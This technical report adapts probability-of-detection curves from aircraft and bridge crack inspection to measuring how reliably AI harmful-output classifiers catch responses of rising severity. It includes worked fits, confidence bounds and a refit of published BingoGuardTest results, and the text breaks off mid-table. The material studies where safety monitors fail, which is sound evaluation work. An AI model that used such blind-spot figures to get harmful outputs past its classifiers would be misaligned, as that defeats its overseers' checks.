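# Reporting AI safety classifier performance as a probability-of-detection curve

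## Detection-probability curves and harmful-output classifiers

A probability-of-detection (POD) curve plots the chance that an inspection will find a flaw against the flaw's size. Engineers use these curves to report which cracks their inspections catch and miss in aircraft parts and bridges. A harmful-output classifier is a model that reads an AI system's response, often together with the user's prompt, and labels it safe or unsafe. Like an inspection, it misses things, but developers usually summarize its misses in one number averaged over every harm in a test set. If people could grade harmful outputs by severity, roughly as they measure cracks by length, developers could plot a classifier's probability of detection against severity.

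### Why one detection rate was not enough

Nondestructive evaluation means examining a part without damaging it. Tian, Maitra and colleagues (2017), in *A Statistical Framework for Improved Automatic Flaw Detection in Nondestructive Evaluation Images*, name aircraft engines, nuclear power plants and oil pipelines among the systems that rely on it. The methods include ultrasound, X-rays and electric currents induced in the metal, but the decision is much the same. An instrument records a response, and the inspector reports a flaw if the response exceeds a threshold. A large crack tends to give a strong response, but the response from a small crack can be hard to distinguish from the noise that a part without flaws produces.

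Damage-tolerance analysis estimates how long a part will stay safe in service if an inspection missed a crack that is growing in it. According to AFGROW's *Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design*, a reference for aircraft structural engineers, the analysis uses a single crack size that the inspection has a high probability of detecting. The engineer assumes that the inspection missed a crack of about that size, calculates its growth under load, and schedules the next inspection before it becomes dangerous. An overall detection rate, such as 85% of cracks, can't be used for this calculation because it doesn't specify a crack size.

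According to the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), the standard handbook on the subject, analysts first calculated a detection rate by dividing the number of cracks found by the number present. Because large cracks are easier to find than small ones, this rate depended on which cracks were in the test. Analysts then sorted the cracks into size ranges and computed a rate for each, but each range had too few cracks to give a reliable rate. Wider ranges gave more stable rates but grouped together cracks of more varied sizes. Analysts solved this by assuming that detection probability is a smooth function of size and estimating that function from all the results at once, usually with a method related to logistic regression.

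Engineers came to prefer the whole curve to a rival approach, the "29 out of 29" test. The tester presents 29 cracks of one chosen size and passes the inspection if it finds them all. An inspection that truly finds 90% of such cracks would find all 29 only about 4.7% of the time (0.9^29), so passing demonstrates at least 90% detection with 95% confidence. AFGROW lists several objections. The test doesn't show how steeply detection falls below the chosen size, and it distinguishes poorly between inspections with high detection rates. Even an inspection that finds 97.6% of the cracks has only about an even chance of passing.

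In the Department of Defense handbook, the ideal curve is a step, with no detections below a critical flaw size and certain detection above it. A flat line at 100% would be worse, because an inspection that reacted to everything could not separate a dangerous crack from a scratch. A classifier that flagged every response would be useless for the same reason.

### Hits, misses and the direction of the bound

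To estimate a curve, testers prepare specimens with cracks whose sizes they know and the inspectors don't. *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023), from the standards body ASTM, defines a hit as an existing flaw that the inspection finds and a miss as an existing flaw that it fails to find. A trial that records only hits and misses yields hit/miss data. The probability of detection, POD(*a*), is the expected fraction of existing flaws of size *a* that the inspection finds. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) notes that *a* traditionally stands for one key characteristic, such as crack length or depth.

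A hypothetical S-shaped curve plots the probability of detecting a crack against its length. The probability starts near zero, reaches 10% at 1 mm, 50% at 2 mm and 90% at 4 mm, and has almost leveled off just short of 100% by 8 mm. The length at which it reaches 90%, here 4 mm, is called a90.

That curve is estimated from a limited number of cracks, and the true curve may lie lower. A second, dashed curve beneath it shows the 95% lower confidence bound. The dashed curve might reach only 80% at 4 mm and 90% at 5.5 mm. The best estimate of the crack size that the inspection detects 90% of the time is then 4 mm, but the smallest size at which the trial has demonstrated 90% detection with 95% confidence is 5.5 mm, which is called a90/95.

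The lower bound on the POD curve corresponds to an upper bound on size. From left to right on the graph, the 90% line meets the solid curve first, then the dashed lower bound at a larger size. ASTM calls for a lower bound on the POD curve and defines a90/95 as a one-sided upper bound on a90. According to the Department of Defense handbook, the best estimate of a90 is too small about half the time, while a90/95 exceeds the true value in 95% of similar experiments. It is easy to confuse the two bounds and report 3 mm, which would exaggerate detection ability instead of providing a safety margin.

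The same applies to severity. Suppose a classifier's best-estimate a90 is grade 6 on a ten-point scale of harm. A cautious report would give a higher grade, perhaps 7, where the evidence supports 90% detection. With fewer test examples, the dashed curve would usually fall further and the reported grade would rise, as it should, because less testing should give a worse reported result.

The convention reflects the Department of Defense handbook's view that a trial should determine "the largest crack the system can miss," rather than the smallest it can find. Finding one small crack once is no evidence that the system will catch a larger one later. However, a90/95 is not literally the largest crack the system can miss. If the true a90 is 4 mm, the inspection misses one 4 mm crack in ten, and ASTM warns that detecting one flaw size with a given probability does not guarantee detecting a larger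 flaw.

### How a classifier works and how developers report it

Developers often call these models guardrails. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison Artificial Analysis made with the chipmaker NVIDIA, distinguishes input guards, which screen the user's prompt, from output guards, which screen the reply. Output guards matter most when an innocent-looking request produces a harmful answer.

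*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight classifier that takes in a user's request, with or without the assistant's response, and returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm in its policy. The classifier flags the item if any score reaches 0.5. The people running the system can change this threshold, and lowering it catches more harm but also flags more harmless text. Automated crack detectors also turn a continuous signal into a hit or a miss by comparing it with a decision threshold.

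Several figures then describe how well the flags match the labels that people, or other models, gave the test items.

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. It is the old found-over-present ratio from crack inspection.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are.
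- The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) does without a fixed threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. IBM's *Granite Guardian* (2024) reached 0.871 on a group of guardrail benchmarks.

These figures can lead to very different conclusions about the same model. Ovalle and colleagues found that their classifier and a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had almost the same F1 on harmful requests, 88.8% against 88.5%. When they set each model's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe requests, their classifier caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. Recall can also rise while a model gets worse at telling the two classes apart. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online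 Moderation* (2026), adding retrieval to a model called Laya raised the share of posts it labeled offensive from 34.3% to 74.3% on one dataset. A model that flags that many posts will catch more of the offensive ones, but Laya's AUROC fell.

The choice of metric therefore matters a good deal, but none of these metrics accounts for severity. Breaking results down by type of harm only partly solves this. At the 5% limit, the Iris classifier caught 61.1% of harmful requests about chemical weapons, but a category like that can include both vague questions and requests for a working recipe.

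Two classifiers can have equal scores and still differ considerably. In an invented example, two classifiers evaluate the same 100 harmful outputs, which a panel has sorted into four grades.

| Severity | Harmful outputs | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 40 | 22 (55%) | 40 (100%) |
| Moderate | 30 | 28 (93%) | 27 (90%) |
| Serious | 20 | 20 (100%) | 11 (55%) |
| Extreme | 10 | 10 (100%) | 2 (20%) |
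| All | 100 | 80 (80%) | 80 (80%) |

Both classifiers have a recall of 80%. If each also flags 5 of 100 harmless outputs, both have a precision of 94% and an F1 of 86.5%. The equal false-alarm rates make the comparison fair, because *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) allows comparisons of POD only between methods with the same probability of a false alarm. Yet A's twenty misses are eighteen mild outputs and two moderate ones, while B's include nine serious outputs and eight extreme ones. AUROC may not distinguish them either, because the only labels it uses are "harmful" and "harmless." Shuffling the severity grades among the harmful outputs would not change any of these metrics.

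The mix of severity grades in the test set can make a single recall figure even more misleading. If each classifier's detection rate at every grade stays the same but the test set changes to 70 mild outputs, 15 moderate, 10 serious and 5 extreme, A's expected recall drops to 67.5% and B's rises to 90%. B now looks much better than A, even though it misses four in five extreme outputs. Early crack inspectors had the same problem when they reported a single detection rate. Detection rates by grade would show B's weakness immediately, but they also need error bars. A's ten out of ten on extreme outputs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 74%.

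The Department of Defense handbook raises a similar objection to the ROC curve. Larger cracks give stronger signals, so each crack size has its own ROC curve, and a single curve doesn't show which size it describes. The handbook says the probability of detection should be related to the severity of the flaw, and adds that "in many cases size is a surrogate for severity." Since crack size is often a stand-in for severity, putting severity on the axis of a classifier's curve is less strange than it first appears. But longer cracks give stronger signals for physical reasons, and there is no guarantee that more harmful text will do the same.

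### The nearest published work

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a POD curve over severity to a harmful-output classifier, based on searches of the preprint literature and the wider web. Those searches could have missed a study that uses different terms, but several lines of related work make the gap fairly easy to see.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply a range of reliability engineering methods to AI, including accelerated testing and failure-mode analysis, but their table matching classical methods to AI uses has no entry for probability-of-detection (POD) curves.

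Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) came close to reporting a detection-probability curve for safety classifiers. The researchers had a model give a random sample of Claude.ai conversations a concern score from 1 to 5, grouped the conversations into clusters, and compared each cluster's average score with how often the company's safety classifiers flagged it. The correlation was 0.71. However, the score measured how likely a conversation was to show concerning behavior, not how severe that behavior was, and a correlation between cluster averages doesn't give the probability of detection at any particular score.

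Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, do put severity on the axis, in a theoretical model. Their subject is tests of what an AI system is able to do, and they assume that such tests line up along a single scale of danger, y. A function r(y) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. If the system's true level is y_t, the chance that testing places it at or above a threshold y* is

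1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t.

The chance is zero when the system sits exactly at the threshold, and it grows as the true danger moves past the threshold, provided the tests in between have some sensitivity. A plot of this chance against y_t looks very much like a POD curve. But it describes whole systems rather than single outputs, and the authors expect that its quantities will usually be hard to measure accurately.

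Researchers have also fitted curves to real model responses, over other variables. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applies a method from the study of human vision to models that read images. It shows them patterns of varying contrast, fits a detection curve for each pattern frequency and prompt, and takes the contrast at 50% detection as the model's threshold.

The closest match in method comes from bridge inspection. In *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026) argue that structural engineers can't judge how useful an inspection is from the usual machine-learning metrics, a criticism that would apply equally to metrics for harmful-output classifiers. Their neural network gives each image a confidence score between 0 and 1. They set a very low threshold, 0.01, turned the scores for 239 images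 into hits and misses, and fitted a curve over crack length. At that threshold, the network missed about 10% of cracks and raised false alarms in 20% of images. The probability of detection varied widely with crack length. The fitted equation gives 50% at about 9 mm, 81% at 50 mm, and 90% only at about 117 mm.

Kompanets and colleagues had scores, a threshold, hits and misses, and a fitted curve, nearly all of which a harmful-output classifier could readily supply. They also had the length of every crack, which bridge inspectors had already marked on the steel.

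## Fitting the curve and bounding it

An analyst fits a detection curve to a list of hits and misses by choosing an equation and finding the constants that best match the results. The mathematics is the same for crack lengths and severity grades, but treating grades as numbers assumes that they are equally spaced.

### The logit curve

Most analysts start from the odds of detection. A POD of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of those odds, ln 9 or about 2.197, is the *logit* of 90%. Logits run from minus infinity to plus infinity, so a straight line can describe them without ever predicting a probability below 0 or above 1:

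ln[POD(*a*) / (1 − POD(*a*))] = b0 + b1·*a*

Solving for the probability gives an S-shaped curve:

POD(*a*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b0 + b1·*a*)))

The slope b1 sets how steeply the curve climbs, and b0 then fixes its position along the size axis. Setting the logit equal to ln 9 gives the size at which detection reaches 90%:

a90 = (ln 9 − b0) / b1

Analysts often use ln *a* in place of *a*. ASTM points out that this forces the curve to start from zero detection at zero size. The earlier hypothetical crack curve, with an a90 of 4 mm, is a logit curve in ln *a* with b0 = −2.20 and b1 = 3.17.

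The analyst chooses the constants by maximum likelihood. Let h be 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and let p be the probability of detection that the curve assigns to a given crack. A hit then contributes a factor p and a miss a factor 1 − p, and the likelihood is the product over all the cracks:

L(b0, b1) = ∏ pᵢ^hᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − hᵢ)

The best constants make the observed results most probable. They satisfy two conditions, Σ(hᵢ − pᵢ) = 0 and Σaᵢ(hᵢ − pᵢ) = 0. The first requires the curve to predict as many hits as the inspector made, and the second requires the predicted total size of the detected cracks to match the actual total. No formula solves these equations directly, so software approaches the answer in repeated steps. ASTM forbids using a curve if the steps haven't converged, and warns that a curve may be unreliable if it took more than twenty steps.

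In an invented trial, an inspector examines ten cracks at each whole millimeter from 1 to 7 and finds 0, 1, 2, 5, 8, 9 and 10 of them, respectively. The best fit has b0 = −5.28 and b1 = 1.32, so a50 is 4.00 mm and a90 is 5.66 mm. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the 70 results are independent. Inspecting the same crack five times would break that assumption and require a different model.

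The constants are easier to interpret in another form. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* writes the line as (*a* − μ)/σ, where μ = −b0/b1 and σ = 1/b1, both in the units of crack size. Here μ is 4.00 mm and σ is 0.76 mm. This form treats the smallest crack size that would be detected as varying from one inspection to the next, and the POD curve is the cumulative distribution of that size. The Department of Defense handbook warns against confusing this distribution with the distribution of the cracks themselves.

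### Four link functions

The logit is one of four *link functions* in the Department of Defense handbook (MIL-HDBK-1823A). A link function is a transformation that connects a probability to the straight line. In the table, z stands for b0 + b1·*a*, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Link | Transformation of p | POD(*a*) | Value at p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | ln(p / (1 − p)) | 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) | 2.197 |
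| Probit | Φ⁻¹(p) | Φ(z) | 1.282 |
| Complementary log-log | ln(−ln(1 − p)) | 1 − exp(−exp(z)) | 0.834 |
| Log-log | −ln(−ln p) | exp(−exp(−z)) | 2.250 |

For any of them, a90 is the value in the last column minus b0, divided by b1. The logit and probit curves are symmetrical about their midpoints and usually look alike. The complementary log-log curve starts slowly and approaches 100% abruptly, and the log-log curve does the reverse.

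The choice matters most at the top of the curve, where a90 lies. Suppose a trial establishes 10% detection at 1 mm and 50% at 2 mm but has few larger cracks. The logit and probit curves through those two points both reach 90% at 3.0 mm. The complementary log-log curve reaches 90% at 2.6 mm, and the log-log curve at 3.6 mm.

The Department of Defense advises comparing the links by deviance, a measure of how far the data scatter around the fitted curve, and finds that the logit is usually best. In one of its worked examples, replacing size with its logarithm raised a90/95 from 0.197 to 0.211 inches, about 7%, on the same data. The department therefore cautions analysts against trying several links and keeping whichever gives the smallest a90/95. A classifier developer would be tempted to do the same, and the simplest safeguard is to name the link before the test.

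### The Wald bound

Even with the right link, 70 results can't determine the curve exactly. Statistical Engineering's *How hit/miss models work* shows ten fitted curves, each based on a random sample of 60 hits and misses from the same known curve. Some of the fitted curves lie close to the true one and others clearly don't, although the samples differ only by chance, and in a real trial the analyst gets only one sample.

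The *Wald* method treats the errors in b0 and b1 as normally distributed. The software reports their variances and covariance, and the standard error of the line at size *a* follows from them:

SE(*a*)² = Var(b0) + 2*a*·Cov(b0, b1) + *a*²·Var(b1)

In the invented trial the variances are 1.514 and 0.0862 and the covariance is −0.345. The standard error is smallest at 4 mm, in the middle of the data, and grows toward both ends. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a one-sided 95% lower bound, because a normal variable falls less than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 95% of the time. a90/95 is the size at which this lower bound reaches 90%:

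b0 + b1·*a* − 1.645·SE(*a*) = ln 9

Moving the standard error to one side and squaring leaves a quadratic equation in *a*:

(b0 + b1·*a* − ln 9)² = 2.706·SE(*a*)²

Its larger root is a90/95, here 6.78 mm. (The smaller root, 5.06 mm, is where the upper bound on the curve reaches 90%.) The fitted curve is at 97.5% at 6.78 mm, and the difference between that and 90% is the allowance for having tested only 70 cracks.

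The coefficient of *a*² in this equation is b1² − 2.706·Var(b1), which is positive only if the slope is more than 1.645 times its standard error. If it isn't, the lower bound eventually falls as size increases and may never reach 90%. The slope in the invented trial is 4.5 times its standard error.

*A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) cites a 1979 work by Wood and Engle for the view that the conventional 90% and 95% figures are arbitrary and reflect a desired degree of caution and the practicalities of testing. Someone worried about extreme harms might want 99% detection, which means replacing ln 9 with ln 99. In the invented trial, a99 is 7.48 mm, which is larger than any crack tested, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of link function.

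### The likelihood-ratio bound

The Wald method relies on the logarithm of the likelihood falling symmetrically from its peak, like a parabola, but with hit-or-miss data it often doesn't. A steep curve and a very steep one may fit the results almost equally well, while a shallow curve quickly becomes implausible. In a Department of Defense example with 92 targets, the region of plausible constants is visibly lopsided, and an ellipse centered on the best estimate matches it poorly.

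The likelihood-ratio method uses the actual shape of the log-likelihood. The analyst picks a candidate value for a90, refits the curve so that it passes through 90% at that size, and records how far the log-likelihood drops below its peak. The candidate remains plausible if the drop is no more than 1.35. This threshold is half of 1.645², because twice the drop approximately follows a chi-square distribution. The largest plausible candidate is a90/95.

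In the invented trial, this gives 6.60 mm, compared with 6.78 mm from the Wald method. A third method, which puts a symmetrical interval around a90 itself, gives 6.43 mm. All three are nominal 95% bounds from the same 70 results, so a report of a90/95 should name the method used.

For hit/miss data, the Department of Defense handbook recommends the likelihood ratio method over the Wald method because its bounds come closer to the stated confidence level. The difference is considered negligible when the inspection records a continuous signal. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, however, describes the Wald method as the most commonly used and usually adequate with 60 or more flaws, provided the data aren't sparse in important parts of the size range.

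Knott and Schubert Kabban (2022), in *Confidence Interval Comparisons For Probability of Detection On Hit/Miss Data*, warn that Air Force studies commonly use Wald intervals with samples too small for the normal approximation. They applied four methods to a large set of simulated hit/miss data: the standard Wald interval, a modified Wald interval, the profile likelihood ratio (the refitting procedure above) and a modified version of it. They varied the sample size, the distribution of the data, how much hits and misses overlapped, and how evenly the data were split between them. They judged each method by the bias of its a90/95 and by whether it produced an a90/95 at all. Both measures are necessary because a method could look accurate by failing to give an answer in the hard cases. They recommend newer methods as more reliable and accurate, which supports the Department of Defense's doubts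 about the standard Wald interval in small trials.

### One size or every size

These bounds are *pointwise*, meaning that the 95% applies to one size at a time. That is enough for a90/95, which exceeds the true a90 whenever the lower bound lies below the true curve at the true a90. But the chance that the dashed line lies below the true curve at *every* size is less than 95%, which matters to a reader who uses the line to find detection rates for mild, serious and extreme harms together.

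A *simultaneous* bound covers the whole curve at once. It is the lower edge of the band formed by drawing the curve for every pair (b0, b1) whose log-likelihood is within 3.00 of its maximum. This set of pairs includes the true pair in about 95% of trials, and when it does, the true curve lies within the band and can't fall below the bound anywhere. In the invented trial, the simultaneous bound reaches 90% at about 7.2 mm, compared with 6.6 mm for the pointwise bound.

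The Department of Defense handbook is ambiguous about its likelihood-ratio bound. It describes the bound as the envelope of curves from a region that contains the true pair of constants in 95% of experiments. Taken literally, this is a simultaneous bound. But the handbook also defines a90/95 as a value that exceeds the true a90 in 95% of experiments, which requires only the smaller log-likelihood drop of 1.35. The two readings differ by more than half a millimeter in a trial of 70 cracks, so it helps to state which drop the analyst used.

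### The 29-out-of-29 test

Testing a single crack size avoids the regression. The test uses 29 cracks because, with only 28, an inspection with a 90% detection rate would find them all 5.2% of the time, just over the 5% limit for 95% confidence.

A tester can allow misses by using more cracks. With 46 cracks and at most one miss, an inspection with a 90% detection rate passes with probability

0.9^46 + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9^45 = 0.048,

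and 45 cracks would not be enough. Allowing two misses takes 61. The larger tests are fairer to good inspections. One that truly finds 95% of the cracks passes the 29-crack test only 23% of the time, the 46-crack test 32% of the time and the 61-crack test 41% of the time. The tester has to fix the number of cracks and allowed misses in advance, though. Adding 17 cracks after a miss in the first 29 gives an inspection two chances to pass, and a 90% inspection would then pass more than 5% of the time.

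According to ASTM, the single-size test gives the minimum detection rate at a chosen crack size, while the fitted curve gives the crack size at which the inspection achieves a chosen detection rate. ASTM excludes single-size test data from its regression procedure because cracks of one size can't be used to estimate how detection changes with size.

The single-size test needs fewer assumptions because it doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. It does require independent trials on targets that fairly represent those of the chosen size. For a classifier, the 29 targets might be extreme outputs, and nobody would need to decide how much worse "extreme" is than "serious." But 29 paraphrases of the same reply wouldn't count as 29 independent trials.

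In the invented trial, the inspector found all ten of the 7 mm cracks. Those ten hits alone support a lower bound of only 74% on the probability of detection, whereas the fitted curve's Wald lower bound at 7 mm is 92%. The extra 18 percentage points come from the other 60 cracks and are only as trustworthy as the assumption that a single smooth curve describes detection at every size.

### When a90/95 doesn't exist

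Suppose instead that the inspector had missed every crack up to 3 mm and found every crack from 4 mm upward. Statisticians call this *complete separation*. The steeper the curve between 3 and 4 mm, the better it fits these results, so the likelihood keeps rising as the slope goes to infinity. The software never converges, and any constants it prints depend on when it stopped. The same thing happens when every target is a hit or every target is a miss.

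A clean step from misses to hits is the Department of Defense's ideal, but the closer an inspection comes to it, the less likely the standard regression is to have a solution. ASTM allows the tester to repeat a separated trial and report the repeat, and calls for a check of the specimens if separation keeps happening. A more direct remedy is to add targets in the gap, here cracks between 3 and 4 mm.

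Another remedy is Firth's correction, which changes the estimate by multiplying the likelihood by the square root of the determinant of the information matrix, a measure of how precisely the data determine the constants. This factor shrinks toward zero as the slope goes to infinity, so the product peaks at a finite slope. If an inspector finds ten out of ten cracks of the same size, the ordinary estimate of the detection rate is 100%, but Firth's is 10.5/11, or 95.5%, as if the inspector had scored an extra half hit and half miss. The correction also reduces the bias of maximum likelihood in small samples.

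Knott and Schubert Kabban (2022), in *Modern Design and Analysis For Hit/Miss Probability of Detection Studies*, tested this correction in simulations with lognormal, Weibull and uniform data. They compared it with ordinary logistic regression, the lasso (which penalizes large coefficients) and a method based on ranked sets of data, using profile likelihood-ratio intervals throughout. They report that too few results, too little overlap between hits and misses, or too uneven a split between them can badly bias an estimate or mean that none exists. This can happen even with a large test set. If a classifier misses only three of a thousand harmful outputs, the results may contain very little information about where its curve rises.

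The likelihood-ratio method doesn't fully solve the problem of a separated trial either, because its chi-square approximation is inaccurate when every result is a hit. For 29 hits out of 29, it gives a 95% lower bound of 95.4% on the detection rate, while the exact binomial calculation gives 90.2%.

### When a90/95 exists but misleads

Knott (2023), in *Advanced Statistical Methodology for the Modern Probability of Detection*, distinguishes studies that produce no solution from those that produce an incorrect one because the data violate the model's assumptions. An incorrect solution is more dangerous, since it can look like an ordinary result.

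A detection curve can fall as severity rises, as it does for the invented classifier B, which caught every mild output but few extreme ones. With its four grades numbered 1 to 4, a logit fit gives b0 = 6.48 and b1 = −2.06, and the formula for a90 returns 2.1. Detection drops below 90% beyond that grade, but a90 reported alone looks like excellent performance, with 90% detection starting just above "moderate." Anyone who publishes a90 should publish the slope too.

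When the slope b1 is near zero, dividing by it can put a90 far outside the tested range in either direction. The lower bound may rise and then fall again, so it crosses 90% twice or not at all. ASTM tells analysts to distrust a bound that flares out at the ends or doesn't roughly follow the shape of the curve.

A single result can also have a large effect. If the inspector in the invented trial had missed one of the ten 7 mm cracks, a90 would rise from 5.66 to 6.08 mm and the Wald a90/95 from 6.78 to 7.38 mm, which is larger than any crack in the trial. ASTM has the analyst investigate such misses, refit the curve without them to measure their influence, and report both fits. The analyst may discard a miss only if an obstruction gave the inspector no opportunity to find the crack. This is a good rule for classifiers too, because an unexpected miss on a very severe output may be the most important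 result in the test.

### Curves with a floor or a ceiling

All four links assume that detection eventually approaches 100%. A classifier might instead level off at a plateau, for instance because it can't read one of the languages in which harmful outputs appear, however severe they are. Letting the curve have its own lower limit c and upper limit d allows for this:

POD(*a*) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−(b0 + b1·*a*)))

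If d is above 90% and c is below it, then

a90 = [ln((0.9 − c) / (d − 0.9)) − b0] / b1,

which reduces to the earlier formula when c = 0 and d = 1. If d is 90% or less, a90 doesn't exist.

The ordinary logit curve will give an a90 even when detection levels off below 90%. For example, a classifier might be tested on 20 harmful outputs at each of ten severity grades and flag 4 at grade 1, 10 at grade 2, 16 at grade 3 and 17 at every grade from 4 to 10, a plateau of 85%. The ordinary fit puts a90 at grade 8.6 and a90/95 at 11.2, which is above the top grade and should at least make the analyst suspicious. With 100 outputs per grade and the same detection rates, a90/95 would fall to 9.5, because more data narrows the uncertainty about the curve even though its shape is wrong. That result looks legitimate, but the classifier doesn't reach 90% detection at any grade.

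ASTM recommends plotting the detection rate in each size range beside the fitted curve, which would show the problem. The curve predicts 47% detection at grade 1, where the actual rate was 20%, and 93% at grade 10, where it was 85%. To test the fit formally, the analyst fits the curve with and without the extra limit, doubles the difference in log-likelihood, and compares the result with 3.84, the 95% point of a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. In the smaller version of the classifier test, with 200 outputs, freeing the upper limit gives a value of about 16.

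The lower limit can matter just as much. The Department of Defense handbook describes an inspection in which some parts contained a tear strap, a reinforcing strip that sometimes produced a signal like a crack's. Inspectors varied in how well they could tell the two apart, and the probability of detecting small flaws never dropped to zero. The handbook also warns that fitting a symmetrical curve to data with many hits at small sizes lowers the estimated probability of detection at large ones. It cites individual inspectors who had a90 values of more than an inch even though they missed none of the 12 flaws larger than about 0.15 inches. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* notes that curves that start above zero because they include false alarms have a separate name, *probability of indication*. A classifier that flags some harmless text will probably have a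 curve of this kind.

Estimating free limits requires enough targets at the ends of the scale. Ten hits out of ten at the highest grade still leave room for a plateau well below 90%, so a small test can't show whether a90 exists. The larger version of the ten-grade test could, because its 595 hits among 700 outputs at grades 4 to 10 put a 95% upper bound of about 87% on the plateau. The correct result to report is that plateau, with no a90.

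## Classifier tests graded by severity, refitted as curves

The most useful published data for a severity curve come from BingoGuardTest, a set of 988 harmful responses at four levels of severity, built by Salesforce researchers. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) reports how often seven classifiers flagged the responses at each level, but doesn't fit detection curves. For two of the classifiers, the percentages can be converted back into hits and misses, which is all the regression needs. The classifiers date from 2025 or earlier, so their results are better treated as worked examples than as a guide to current performance.

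### The rubric and the responses

The rubric covers 11 topics, including weapons, self-harm, privacy invasion and misinformation. Seven considerations raise or lower a response's level:

- whether it aims to educate or to cause harm
- whether it discusses, instructs or endorses
- whether it affects individuals or whole groups
- whether it is harmful in every context or only in some
- whether it reports facts or gives opinions
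- whether it warns against the harm or supports it
- whether it is graphic

Each topic has its own definitions of the levels. For weapons, level 1 includes toy weapons, licensed weapons and news reports. Level 2 includes general instructions that nobody could act on. Level 3 includes detailed instructions for buying or moving ordinary weapons illegally. Level 4 includes content that promotes chemical or nuclear weapons or gives detailed instructions for them.

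Starting a curve at level 1 is awkward because many policies would count level 1 responses as harmless. Yin and colleagues left these responses out of the safe-or-unsafe training data for their own classifier after finding that they hurt performance on other benchmarks. They suggest that the benchmarks' different policies were the reason. A "miss" at level 1 may therefore be a disagreement about what counts as harm.

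The responses are manufactured, like many of the cracks used in inspection trials. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on 300 harmful responses so that it would answer harmful questions, then prompted chat models to rewrite its answers at each of the four levels. Human annotators kept the rewrites that matched the intended level. This method gives good control over severity, but rewriting can also change the style. Some of the published level 4 examples are oddly cheerful, and a classifier might react to the tone instead of the harm.

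To check the grading, annotators labeled 200 of the responses, with at least three people grading each one. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53. The ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha, which penalizes confusing levels 1 and 4 more than confusing levels 3 and 4, was 0.67. The higher ordinal figure suggests that most disagreements were between nearby levels. Cohen's kappa between the final label and one randomly chosen annotator's label was 0.57. The paper's main text describes the annotators as six independent people, but its appendix describes them as five of the paper's authors. Authors who helped develop the rubric may agree on it more than outsiders would.

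### Detection rates at four levels

The seven classifiers were Meta's LlamaGuard2 and LlamaGuard3, Google's ShieldGemma, the research models MD-Judge and WildGuard, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o, and BingoGuard-8B, which the Salesforce team trained. The table gives the percentage of responses each one flagged.

| Classifier | Level 1 (128) | Level 2 (302) | Level 3 (299) | Level 4 (259) | All (988) |
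|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard2 | 8.5 | 39.7 | 73.4 | 65.6 | 52.3 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 58.6 |
| MD-Judge | 17.2 | 62.3 | 90.3 | 90.4 | 72.3 |
| WildGuard | 6.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 | 65.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7 | 69.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 68.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 76.5 |
| BingoGuard-8B | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 79.4 |

Every classifier's detection rate was at least three times as high at level 3 as at level 1. The overall column doesn't show this, or where the classifiers differ. BingoGuard-8B beat GPT-4o by 6.7 percentage points at level 2 but by only 1.8 at level 3, and it did slightly worse at level 1. BingoGuard-8B also had an advantage, because the researchers drew the test and the seed examples for its training data from the same pool of audited responses.

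All 988 responses are harmful, so the test provides no false-alarm rate to set beside these figures.

Each level has enough responses to check for 90% detection with 95% confidence without fitting a curve. The check uses the same binomial calculation as the 29-out-of-29 test, but with more targets and some misses allowed. A classifier can miss up to 21 of the 299 responses at level 3, or 17 of the 259 at level 4, and still pass.

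BingoGuard-8B and ShieldGemma pass at both levels. GPT-4o passes at level 3, but its published 93.3% at level 4 lies between the rates for 17 and 18 misses, so whether it passes there is unclear. The other four classifiers fail at both levels. These results are approximate for all classifiers except MD-Judge and LlamaGuard3, because the published rates for the other five don't all correspond to whole numbers of responses.

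### A curve that certifies too much

MD-Judge's published rates match 22, 188, 270 and 234 hits at the four levels. (The last is 90.35%, which the paper gives as 90.4%.) Treating the levels as the numbers 1 to 4, the maximum-likelihood logit curve is

ln[POD / (1 − POD)] = −2.39 + 1.375 × level.

MD-Judge's fitted curve has an a90 of 3.34 and a Wald a90/95 of 3.52. Level 4 is the only level above 3.52, so the usual reading would be that MD-Judge catches at least 90% of level 4 responses, with 95% confidence.

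The level 4 results don't support this. MD-Judge caught 234 of 259 responses, and the exact 95% lower bound on its detection rate is 86.8%. The next table compares the fitted curve with the observed results.

| Level | Flagged | Observed rate | Fitted curve | Misses predicted | Misses observed | Direct 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
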